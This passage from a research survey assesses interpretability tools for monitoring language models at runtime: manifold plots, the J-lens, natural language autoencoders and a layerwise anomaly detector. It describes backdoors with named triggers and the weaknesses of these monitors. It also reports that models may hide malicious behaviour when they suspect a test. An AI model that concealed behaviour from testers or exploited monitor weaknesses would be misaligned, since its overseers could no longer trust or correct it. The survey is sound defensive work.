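In a second experiment, networks learned several tasks in turn, and those that forgot earlier tasks most also showed a sudden collapse of structure whenever the task changed. Xie and colleagues later extended M-PHATE to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and tested it on artificial systems whose true geometry they knew. All these pictures show how a network learns, whereas a runtime monitor tracks a trained network as it processes a new input.

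### Attention and feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B on excerpts from books written before 1919 and recorded vectors at six points in every block. They used 128 excerpts of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 excerpts of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA-7B, or 131,072 tokens per model. They name the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest version. Their main finding is that, in the middle blocks of both models, the outputs of the attention parts and the feed-forward parts occupy different regions. They believe nobody had documented this before.

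In the PCA plots, each dot is an average over all the excerpts at one position. Averaging 64 independent states shrinks their random scatter eightfold, so the averages can look cleanly separated even when the individual states overlap. The UMAP plots are better evidence. Ning and colleagues fitted the UMAP map to 100,000 random states, then plotted a different random sample of 500,000 without averaging, and the two regions appeared in every run. The result is about how a transformer divides its work, and it isn't useful to a monitor as a detector because the part that produced each vector is already known.

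The appendix on UMAP's stability may be more useful to a monitor's designer. In some runs on LLaMA, a few outliers landed so far from the other points that nearly all the rest were squeezed into a small patch of the plot. Ning and colleagues looked for these outliers in 15 of the 64 excerpts and found them in two. One excerpt had a single outlier among 90,068 states, a feed-forward output at the full stop after the title of a recipe for Russian pancakes. The other had 137, all from the attention part of one block and nearly all at the same formatting symbol. Other instances of that symbol were not outliers.

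The recipe's outlier and one of the outliers at the symbol almost coincided on the map, but in the original space their directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. Maps fitted to 500,000 states nearly always had extreme outliers, while many fitted to 100,000 had none. A full day of adjusting settings did not fix the problem. An operator watching such a display might well mistake a lone, distant dot for an alarm, although nothing suggests that LLaMA was misbehaving when it processed the pancake recipe.

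Ning and colleagues also plotted token position using six principal components, two at a time, which gave 15 plots per model. In GPT-2, all 15 showed a clear pattern, because the vectors that encode position form a helix in many dimensions. The plot of the first two components shows only a small part of this structure. In LLaMA, the pattern faded after the first few components, and the researchers could not tell from the plots whether it came from the model's encoding of position or from the growing amount of preceding text.

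### Reasoning steps without words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. They feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, so a text monitor cannot check this reasoning. In the July 2026 workshop paper *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues examined two such methods, CODI and COCONUT. Both models build on the smallest GPT-2, with hidden states of 768 numbers. Each model took six hidden steps on each of 8,792 school mathematics problems, for a total of 52,752 states per model.

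They used PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE only for display and computed every metric from the original 768 numbers. One metric compares the lengths of successive steps:

$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|}{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|}$$

where $z_t$ is the state at step $t$. If a step of length 1 is followed by a step of length 2, $\lambda$ is 0.69. Values for CODI were negative throughout, so its steps kept getting shorter. COCONUT showed a sharp positive spike at the third step, which Duraipandian and colleagues interpret as the model exploring several lines of reasoning. The formula shows only that one step was longer than the last, and they accept that linking it to reasoning would take causal experiments.

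The plots separated early steps from late ones but did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the PCA plot for COCONUT, the average paths for correct and incorrect answers overlapped, and t-SNE gave only a weak signal. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that linear PCA cannot separate the two groups in this model. This is true of the two components they plotted, but a probe on all 768 numbers in the hidden state might still separate the groups, because the difference between them could lie in a direction along which the states vary little.

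Elsewhere they read too much into positions in a plot. They suggest that the model may take a shortcut between the first and last steps because these lie close together in COCONUT's PHATE plot. Comparing the states directly in 768 dimensions would show whether they are close, but even that would not prove that the model skips the middle steps. They also state in the discussion that shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but report slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models in the appendix. A reader can spot this contradiction because path length is a number, whereas a disagreement about the shape of a cloud would be much harder to settle.

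### Proposals for runtime use

A live display would have to place each new state as it arrives. PCA does this easily because its formula stays the same once the two directions are fixed. UMAP can also add dots to an existing map, as Ning and colleagues did. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing a new state, so the algorithm has to run again, which may rearrange the whole picture. PHATE, in the form described above, has the same drawback because it works from the distances between all pairs of states.

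A limited search found no peer-reviewed system that shows an operator a live manifold image. It did find a doctoral project and two prototypes on the forum of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The doctoral project, a partnership between the University of Edinburgh and the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics, concerns image networks in semiconductor factories. According to the November 2025 project page, some of these networks run with no way of checking their answers. The project aims to learn what activations look like in normal operation, capture them in real time without slowing the network, and warn of drift. The system would combine statistical, neural and manifold-based signals into advice that operators with different technical backgrounds can act on. The project also includes research on how to present that advice, which most work on hidden states leaves out. The page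 gives no results and does not specify whether operators would see a picture of the manifold.

*Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama* is an unreviewed forum post about a small language model. For each generated token, the author's program records the length of the last hidden state, how sharply the path of hidden states turns, how uncertain the model is about the next word and a few similar quantities. It groups tokens with similar values into regions, labelled "stable", "oscillation", "collapse" and so on, and describes an answer as a route through them. The author also tried to improve answers by steering the model towards better regions. This changed the route, but the answers could still be wrong, and the author concluded that stability while the model runs does not imply a correct answer.

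A commenter built a similar map from scratch, using 24 generated texts of up to 96 tokens each. The commenter fitted the map on some of the texts, then applied it unchanged to the others. Those texts visited the five regions in almost the same proportions. However, the regions depended little on the hidden vectors themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, a map based only on the model's confidence and the movement of its states agreed with the full map at 0.85, while a map based only on the hidden vectors scored 0.05. The typical visit to a region lasted one token, which is hard to reconcile with an attractor that holds the state in place.

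The commenter's first attempt also produced two clean clusters, which contained only the first and second tokens of every text. The program had entered zeros for measurements that depend on earlier tokens, and the clustering algorithm treated those zeros as real values.

LIMEN, the second prototype, measures how a token's state moves from layer to layer, including how long and indirect its path is and how sharply it turns. *Prototype of LIMEN Runtime Audit* describes a program that analyzes arrays the user has already exported and produces a written report, so despite its name, this version does not monitor a model while it runs. The paper presents the program as a descriptive tool and does not claim that it can predict the quality of answers.

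A commenter tested LIMEN's measurements by deliberately damaging two small Qwen2.5 models as they ran, for example by skipping a block. Features from the current run alone detected the damage with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When the damage was also in an unfamiliar place, the AUROCs fell to 0.59 and 0.58. A threshold chosen for one model did not work reliably on the other, and the features could not predict how severe the damage was. The tests are informal, like the prototype, but they point to an obstacle for a general-purpose alarm.

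*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) makes hidden states visible in a different way, by passing them to the image generator of a model that can produce both text and images. The resulting drawing shows a concept that the model may be using without naming it. An operator could recognise a drawing of an elephant without any training in geometry. However, the method suits objects that can be drawn, and many things a monitor should catch, such as an intention to deceive, have no obvious appearance. The paper also offers a way to train the hidden states to give better drawings, but using it would alter the model being monitored.

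### From a picture to a detector

Studies of detection often include plots alongside their test results. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) includes PCA and t-SNE plots that show partial clustering of true and hallucinated answers. Its evidence that a detector works comes from probes tested on 5,000 separate examples and does not depend on the plots. Hidden State Forensics, a detector trained on labelled examples, also comes with t-SNE plots. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) has PCA plots of every third layer of a billion-parameter model.

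Suppose a plot shows 100 harmless states, and none of them falls inside the harmful cluster. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. This estimate assumes that somebody drew the cluster's boundary before seeing those 100 states. In most plots, the algorithm arranges all the states at once, and the viewer draws the boundary afterwards.

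The t-SNE example with distances of 31.64 and 31.76 also shows why a useful plot may not be enough to build an alarm. The neighbours are in the same order as in the well-separated data, so a plot like this can support the claim that similar states tend to share a label. But an alarm needs a threshold, which here would have to fall between two distances only 0.12 units apart. A small change in the model's inputs or arithmetic could push states across it.

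Dimension reduction can still help a monitor that produces no pictures. *Grounding Probes* (2026) compresses states of up to 5,120 numbers to 512 principal components before training a probe for hallucinations, so the probe learns 513 parameters instead of up to 5,121. After training, the compression and the probe's weights combine into a single list of weights for the original state, and scoring takes under half a millisecond. PCA is convenient here but not necessary, because a carefully tuned probe on the full state did marginally better.

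Plots are most useful early on, before researchers know what to measure. They can reveal mistakes in a dataset, such as the two clusters made of zeros, and suggest patterns to test on new data. The commenter on the TinyLlama map proposed a good way to do this, which is to freeze the map and then check whether a token's region predicts something that wasn't used to draw it, such as a wrong answer or the start of a repetition. To show that a model uses a shape in its computation, as some models use a helix for counting, researchers also have to change the hidden states and check whether the output changes as the shape implies.

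## Experiments that change hidden states to test what their shape means

Probes and plots can show that a hidden state contains information, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, researchers alter a hidden state partway through the computation, let the model continue, and compare the output with what it would otherwise have been. For example, a toy model's hidden state might have two numbers, where the second is always a copy of the first and the model picks its next word from the first alone. A probe trained on the second number would predict the word perfectly, and a plot of it would separate the words neatly, but only overwriting the first would change the word.

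Ablation removes part of a state, usually everything along a few chosen directions. Patching replaces part of it with the corresponding part of the state from a different input. Steering adds a vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction that seems to represent some concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Any of these can make the model's output worse just by disturbing the state, so a good experiment also makes a comparable change in random directions. A change that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may hold another copy or rebuild it from earlier tokens.

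### Counting characters along a helix

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line will break, a language model needs a count of the characters already in the line, but its input is a sequence of token numbers that doesn't include the tokens' lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem.

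In Gurnee and colleagues' running example, lines wrap at 50 characters, and the last line ends with "also called" at 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51, so the correct output is a line break. In a second version of the prompt, they ask for a different element, and "tin" fits because it brings the line only to 46.

To find the character count inside the model, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. A linear probe predicted the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$) even though the averages don't lie along a straight line, so a probe's accuracy can be misleading about the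 shape.

The curve bends through six dimensions, which lets it keep neighbouring counts separate without making any vector much longer than the others. If 150 counts instead sat at equal intervals along a ray from zero, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and the model's rescaling of its states would make the larger counts hard to tell apart.

Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the directions containing the curve in one early layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token, using random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. The effect was large only where the next token was a line break.

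In a finer experiment, they changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to other values:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average state for count $c$. They made this change in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a correspondingly smaller count. This altered whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the change to the six-dimensional part of the state. Patching is stronger evidence than ablation because it shows that a different position on the curve acts as a different count, whereas ablation shows only that the model needs something in those six dimensions.

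### Comparing the count with the line width

The count is useful only when compared with the line width, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention part, makes this comparison. It transforms the current token's state into a query vector and an earlier token's state into a key vector, and attends more to the earlier token when the inner product of query and key is large.

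A simplified version with a circle shows how this can detect the end of a line. Suppose each extra character moves the count 2 degrees around the circle, line widths use the same scale, and the head rotates every count forward by 10 degrees. The inner product for count $i$ and width $k$ is then

$$\cos\big(2^\circ (k-i) - 10^\circ\big)$$

The head responds most strongly when $k-i=5$, five characters before the end of the line of text, whatever the line's width. If the model represented $i$ and $k$ along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and $i \times k$ has no peak near the boundary.

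Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this with the real curves. The model needs several of them, because a single head responds similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads have different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate "fits" from "does not fit". On real text, the boundary the researchers derived from averages predicted whether a line break should come next with an AUROC of 0.91.

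Their account also led them to a way of disrupting the model's line-break prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the prediction, although the line length was the same. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction substantially were mostly related to code or delimiters. A monitor that read the count from the helix would presumably have reported the model's distorted estimate instead of the actual line length.

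Other researchers have looked for the same structure in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) follows the same steps in Llama-3.1-8B, including ablating the top three components at layer 5, and suggests that a helix-like shape is a reasonable target for training a model to break lines better. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and finds that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks, so an operator couldn't assume that a larger model has a cleaner version of a smaller model's curve.

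The original study took a lot of work, even though the researchers knew what quantity they were looking for. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, went badly. They had not realised that the model treats the current count and the line width as separate quantities, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They made progress after an automatic method decomposed the states into millions of simple features, ten of which tracked the count. They call their success "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that find such shapes without supervision. These methods matter for monitoring because researchers can label a state with a character count but not with an exact amount of deceptive intent.

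### Testing one shape against another

A helix in a PCA plot invites the question of whether some other shape would fit as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn that question into a contest between candidate shapes. Their method, SMDS, needs a label for every state, such as the date mentioned in the prompt. The researcher proposes a shape by specifying how far apart any two labels should be. For a circle of dates, with labels $y$ running from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the distance is

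$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|$$

The first and last days of the year are then at distance 0, while on a straight line they would be at the maximum distance of 1. SMDS next looks for a matrix $W$ that projects the hidden states into three dimensions so that their distances match the proposed ones, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(h_i-h_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2$$

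The method scores the result on states not used for fitting. The score, called stress, is the sum of the squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. The method selects the shape with the lowest stress.

Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and on two larger Llamas. Each prompt described three people and ended with a cue for one of their names. Dates formed a circle. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which a step from days to weeks is about as long as one from months to years, although the researchers warn that their choice of durations may have caused this. In a separate test with cities, a sphere scored modestly higher than flat, cylindrical and other alternatives in all three models tested. In the small Llama model, for example, the sphere scored 2.285 and the runner-up 2.118, on a logarithmic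 scale where higher is better.

The shape also depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring, the dates formed separate clusters at the end of the prompt instead of a circle. A monitor calibrated on one kind of question could therefore flag an ordinary change of task as abnormal behaviour.

To find out whether the small Llama model used these structures, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to its first layer at the last token of the date or time. They used the three tasks with the best accuracy, where damage would be easiest to see. Accuracy fell when the noise was confined to the directions SMDS had found, even when there were only two of them. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

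The noise test shows that the model depends on those directions, but not that it depends on a circle, because noise would also harm a model that used the same two directions as a simple lookup table. SMDS is also limited to comparing shapes that somebody has proposed, as its designers acknowledge. Scores for different shapes were often close, and it took repeated resampling to identify the best one. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once and use different ones for different tasks.

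### Moving along a curve instead of a straight line

Ordinary steering pushes a state in a straight line, so if a model's states lie on a curve, steering can push them off it. Suppose the dates of the year form a circle with a radius of 1. The straight path from 1 January to 2 July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every date. Halfway along the straight path from 1 January to 2 April, the state is 0.71 from the centre, so it is also off the circle. The model might give a muddled answer at these points because it has never processed such states. A path along the circle from 1 January to 2 April passes through February and March, where the model has produced states before.

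The counting experiment moved states along the curve in this way. Each $\mu_c$ is the average of real states with count $c$, so increasing $c$ traces out the helix. Comparing the two routes directly could test whether the model uses the curve. If it does, intermediate points along the curve should produce intermediate counts or dates, while the shortcut should produce abrupt or incoherent changes. Tiblias and colleagues name steering as a promising use for the shapes that SMDS recovers.

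However, researchers must know where a curve runs before they can follow it. For counts and dates, they can collect labelled examples at every point. A concept such as "how suspicious the model is" has no agreed scale, so it is hard to say where its curve runs or which direction along it means more suspicion.

### The J-space, a readout in single words

Words can also describe a hidden state, and an operator can understand them without geometry. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. According to Anthropic's summary, the lens looks for the pattern of activity for each vocabulary word that makes Claude more likely to use that word later.

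The method starts from small nudges. A slight change to the state at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer states at the same token and at later ones. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average of these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its next token, gives a ranking of words. Averaging over many prompts picks out what a state tends to make the model say in general, rather than what it happens to say in one conversation. The J-space is the set of states formed by adding a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

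In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. As the model wrote "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. When the instruction was to work out $3^2-2$, "nine" appeared in the lens and then, at later layers, "seven", though there was no sign of either task in the copied sentence.

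The researchers tested the lens by swapping concepts. When they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, it answered soccer. They measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, swapped the two values and left the rest of the state alone. The model then reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

A further test asked whether the J-space has a special role or whether any direction related to the concept would do. The researchers took the model's full vector for each concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They scaled all the changes to the same size and counted a swap as successful if the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers:

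| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder, about 93% of the variance | 5% |

When the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space at later layers, the remainder's effect on the answer fell to zero. A PCA plot could easily miss the small part that determined the model's report, because that part accounts for little of the variance.

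The J-space leaves out much of what the model uses. In another experiment, Sonnet read a passage in the past tense. When a question before the passage asked when the events took place, the word "past" appeared in the lens. When the question asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared, although the model still predicted the correct tense. A word's absence from the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

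### Two assessments of the J-space

Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the work. In one, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that Anthropic was still revising the report during their discussions, partly in response to their questions. In another, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) finds the evidence for some kind of working memory persuasive and expects the lens to be moderately useful for audits. He thinks it is good at suggesting explanations for a model's strange behaviour but less good at confirming them, and he expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives.

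Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 short prompts to build the lens. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. In questions that require two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate country. Anthropic had found the reverse at the relevant layers, which was one reason to believe the model reasons through the intermediate step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy.

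Nanda is also wary of one result that matters for safety testing. Anthropic reports that removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space can bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise conceals, apparently because it suspects a test. Nanda points out that the change may just make the model less likely to write those words. If a model behaves well partly because it has written "this looks like a test", suppressing the phrase would change its behaviour without showing anything about a hidden belief. He still expects a real effect in the same direction.

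Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, makes a more fundamental objection to Anthropic's comparison of the J-space to the global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes. Hoel argues that the comparison is circular, because the J-lens measures how strongly a state tends to produce words, and the researchers then find that the J-space supports verbal report. He also criticises how they separate the workspace from the final layers, which prepare the next word. The researchers concede in their paper that this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc".

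Hoel's objection is mainly about consciousness, and the paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. A monitor can work even if the workspace theory is false, as long as the words in the lens correspond to something the model uses, and the swaps are evidence that they do in Sonnet. His other point matters more in practice. Anthropic showed that Sonnet's layers divide sharply into three blocks, but an outside analysis that Hoel cites did not find the same blocks in open models. He notes that it was not an exact replication. Nanda also saw a different pattern in Qwen, with four or five overlapping bands. If the useful layers differ this much between models, an operator would have to find them again in each new one.

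### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens produces lists of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, developed a way to get whole sentences, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the state:

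$$h \;\rightarrow\; z \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

At first the text is uninformative and the reconstruction is poor. Training rewards both models when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, so the verbaliser learns to include details that the reconstructor can use, and the reconstructor learns to interpret them. According to Anthropic, the explanations become more informative as the reconstruction improves. This training doesn't require examples of correct explanations, which nobody has. Anthropic uses NLAs when auditing its models.

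The weakness is that the two models could score well by using a private code. If the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every state connected with deception, and the reconstructor learned to turn "banana" back into such a state, the score would be excellent but a human reader would learn nothing. The actual explanations are much more plausible, but they can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a text is sufficient to identify a state. An incorrect description can pass that test. They compare this with the reasoning a model has learned to write alongside its answers, which need not accurately describe how it reached them.

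*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test of a similar system by the researcher Chalnev that supports this distinction. The system's explanations could be used to identify the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by chance, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states. A monitor mostly needs to classify states, for example as deceptive or not, and an explanation that distinguishes a state from 999 others may not provide that classification.

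More training may not solve the problem. In the original study, training did not remove the false claims, although one would expect it to, because deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The share of unsupported claims remained substantial, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three open models it rose as reconstruction improved. A modified training method called Flow-NLA limited the increase while keeping much of the gain in usefulness. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the developers of NLAs had warned that the training objective does not force the explanations to be faithful.

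Nanda, too, says he is not confident enough in NLAs to treat their output as the correct answer when testing other methods. When Anthropic compared NLAs with the J-lens for detecting that a model suspects it is being tested, the two tended to agree. Nanda counts this as some support for both, but notes that both depend on the structure of the model's word vectors and so could share errors.

A forum user, Viswanath, responded to his doubts by inserting known concepts into a model's states, so the correct answer was known. The NLA named the concepts and produced no false positives in four control conditions. The test was informal and, as Viswanath acknowledges, used artificial insertions. A strong, isolated concept is probably easier to describe than the mixture of weak signals in an ordinary state.

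Researchers could also test an explanation by changing the hidden state it describes. Suppose an NLA generates an explanation that the model is planning to end a line of verse with "night". A researcher could change that word to "day", have the reconstructor produce a new state from the edited text, and put that state into the model. If the line then ended in "day", the original explanation would have described something the model uses. Other claims in the explanation would need their own tests, because they could be wrong even if this one was accurate.

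### States that researchers can read but not control

Reading a state is often easier than controlling a model with it. Nanda gives one reason, which a small calculation makes clear. Suppose the lens has found a direction $v$ that only roughly matches the model's true direction $u$ for a concept, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. When the concept is present at strength 1, the score along $v$ is 0.6. When it is absent, the score is 0, so a monitor can still tell the two apart if there is little noise. But removing everything along $v$ leaves

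$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

of the concept in place. Steering with $v$ is no cleaner, since a push of length 1 moves the state only 0.6 in the intended direction and 0.8 sideways, where it may disturb something unrelated.

A second reason is that models copy information. Tiblias and colleagues found readable date structures in many layers, but adding noise in one place had less effect at later layers than at the first. They think that by then the information had spread to other tokens, from which the model could rebuild the structure.

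A model may also hold the information but fail to use it. The Qwen and Gemma models formed much the same shapes for dates and times as the Llama models did. But only the Llama models answered the questions about them better than chance, and a cleaner shape went with higher accuracy only among the Llama models. So a probe might find the right date in the hidden states of a model that is about to give the wrong name.

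An alarm can work without control, because it only has to stop the answer or call a person. But its operator has less reason to expect it to keep working. If the model doesn't use the direction that the alarm reads, the connection between that direction and bad behaviour may hold only in the calibration data, and a change of topic or further training could break it without changing how the model behaves. Correcting the model automatically is more demanding, because the operator would need to know that changing the state fixes the error and to check how many right answers the change makes wrong.

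## Alarms calibrated only on normal behaviour

An operator cannot collect examples of an attack that nobody has invented yet, but can build an alarm from harmless inputs alone. The operator measures how the hidden states of these inputs usually vary, and the alarm stops any input whose hidden states depart too far from that. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does this with 200 harmless examples. Its method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), works at prefill, so it can withhold an answer before the model writes any of it.

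They test it on three threats. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a code word, appears in the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model past its safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email.

### From 200 harmless prompts to a threshold

LCF takes the hidden states of the last prompt token and computes the difference between adjacent layers:

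$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

In a residual stream, the difference between the states before and after a layer is what that layer's attention and feed-forward parts added. Min and colleagues expect the state to change smoothly on a harmless prompt and abruptly when a trigger or jailbreak redirects the model.

The next step measures how unusual each layer's addition is. The calibration examples supply an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in $\delta_\ell$, and the layer's score is

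$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j} - \mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

A Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between the numbers needs only a mean and a variance for each number. For a width of 4,096, that is 8,192 quantities per layer, far fewer than a full covariance matrix requires. But it cannot detect an addition in which each number is ordinary and only the combination is unusual.

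A typical score at this width is about 64, because each standardised number contributes about 1 to a sum of 4,096. The spread of the scores differs between layers, so LCF standardises once more:

$$z_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - \bar{s}_\ell}{\hat{\sigma}_\ell}$$

If scores at one layer average 64 with a standard deviation of 5, a prompt that scores 74 there gets a $z$ of 2. A model with 32 layers yields 32 of these z-scores per prompt, and a second Mahalanobis distance combines them, this time with the correlations included:

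$$D = \sqrt{(z-\bar{z})^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (z-\bar{z})}$$

Here $\hat{\Sigma}$ describes how the layers' z-scores vary together. For 32 layers it has 528 separate entries, too many to estimate well from 200 examples. Min and colleagues make the estimate more stable with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one in which the layers are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

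The threshold comes from the same 200 examples. An example that helped to fit $\hat{\Sigma}$ tends to look normal under it, so LCF leaves out each example in turn, refits $\hat{\Sigma}$ to the other 199 and scores the one it left out. It then sets the threshold so that 10 percent of these scores exceed it. A prompt whose $D$ exceeds the threshold gets a fixed safety message instead of an answer. The extra arithmetic slows the model by at most 0.1 percent.

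False-alarm rates should then be about 10 percent, but they are usually higher. Only two of the 56 backdoor tests described below had rates under 10 percent. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200, which is possible if many tests share the same unlucky sample. Another possible cause is that the leave-one-out step covers only the last stage, so each calibration example still contributes to the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ it is measured against. This makes it look slightly more normal than a new prompt would.

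### Layers that break their usual agreement

A case with two layers shows what makes $D$ large. Suppose their z-scores have a correlation of 0.8, so that the two usually rise and fall together. Then

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2(0.8)z_1z_2}{1-0.8^2}$$

| z-scores | $D$ with correlation 0.8 | $D$ with no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| (2, 0) | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| (2, −2) | 6.3 | 2.8 |

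Each layer deviates by 2 in the first and last rows, but the last row's score is three times as high. A deviation in one layer alone also scores higher than the same deviation in both layers. $D$ therefore rises most when the layers don't agree as they usually do.

In the example, correlation between layers lowers the score of a shared deviation from 2.8 to 2.1. The effect is stronger with more layers. If 32 layers all have pairwise correlations of 0.8, a shared shift of 2 standard deviations adds only about 5 to $D^2$, which averages roughly 32 on harmless prompts. With uncorrelated layers, the same shift would add 128. Shrinkage weakens this effect somewhat because it lowers the estimated correlations. Min and colleagues instead write that a signal spread over several correlated layers gives a high $D$ even if no single layer stands out. That can still be right where layers are only weakly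 correlated, or where an attack produces a pattern across layers that harmless prompts rarely show.

The second possibility fits their measurements of which layers carry the signal. When they scored each layer separately, the best layer for detecting a backdoor was in the last third of Gemma-2 in 11 of 14 cases, but in the middle third of Llama-3 in 7 of 14. Jailbreaks had their largest effect in the first few layers. If the late layers deviate while the early ones stay normal, the layers no longer agree, and $D$ should be high.

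Min and colleagues also assign prompt injections to the middle layers, and they call the three-band pattern preliminary. Their figures only partly support that assignment, because text injected into programming questions had its strongest effect in the late layers of three of the four models.

### Fifty-six backdoors

Min and colleagues ran the backdoor tests on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning each one 14 times. Half of the resulting models learned to answer a triggered prompt with "You are stupid!" and the other half learned to refuse it. The seven triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic", the opening words "Discussing OpenAI", the line "Current year: 2024" and a rewrite of the request in archaic English. Each test used about 200 triggered and 200 ordinary prompts. Without a defence, almost every trigger worked.

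| Model | Triggered prompts that still succeeded | The same, with excluded models counted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

LCF stopped nearly all the attacks but withheld between one in eight and one in six harmless answers. The section on audits covers how such false-alarm rates add up in use.

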